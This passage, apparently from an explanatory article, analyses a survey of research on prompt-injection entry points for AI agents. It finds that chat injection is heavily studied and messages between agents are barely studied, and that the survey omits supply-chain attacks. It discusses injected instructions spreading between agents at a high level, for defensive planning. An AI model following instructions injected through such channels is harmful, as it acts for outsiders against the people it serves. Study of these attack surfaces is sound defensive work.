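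The five rows add up to 108, so many of the papers must cover more than one entry point.

The roughly eightfold difference between chat and messages between agents more likely reflects how easy each is to study than how dangerous each is. A researcher with an account and a list of prompts can run thousands of chat trials in a day. Testing messages between agents requires building several agents, giving them different jobs and deciding how far each should trust the others. The survey also found that most agents in the literature work alone, which leaves few channels between agents to attack.

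Earlier work makes the imbalance worse. Once a benchmark for user queries exists, researchers can easily test new attacks on them and compare the results with older ones, which gives them a reason to choose the same entry point. Most defences in the survey also target injection, and few address instructions that spread from one agent to another.

How dangerous a channel is depends on how many outsiders can write to it, how often the model follows what they write, and what the system then lets the model do. A count of papers measures none of these. The survey also leaves out the supply chain, which was the route behind the best-documented losses, including those from LiteLLM and Trivy.

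The paper count is more useful as a guide to where evidence is thin. The parcel firm can compare dozens of studies before deciding how to protect its chat window, but it has only five papers to consult about the reports its partner's agent sends. The firm would probably learn more from a new experiment on those reports than from another one on chat.
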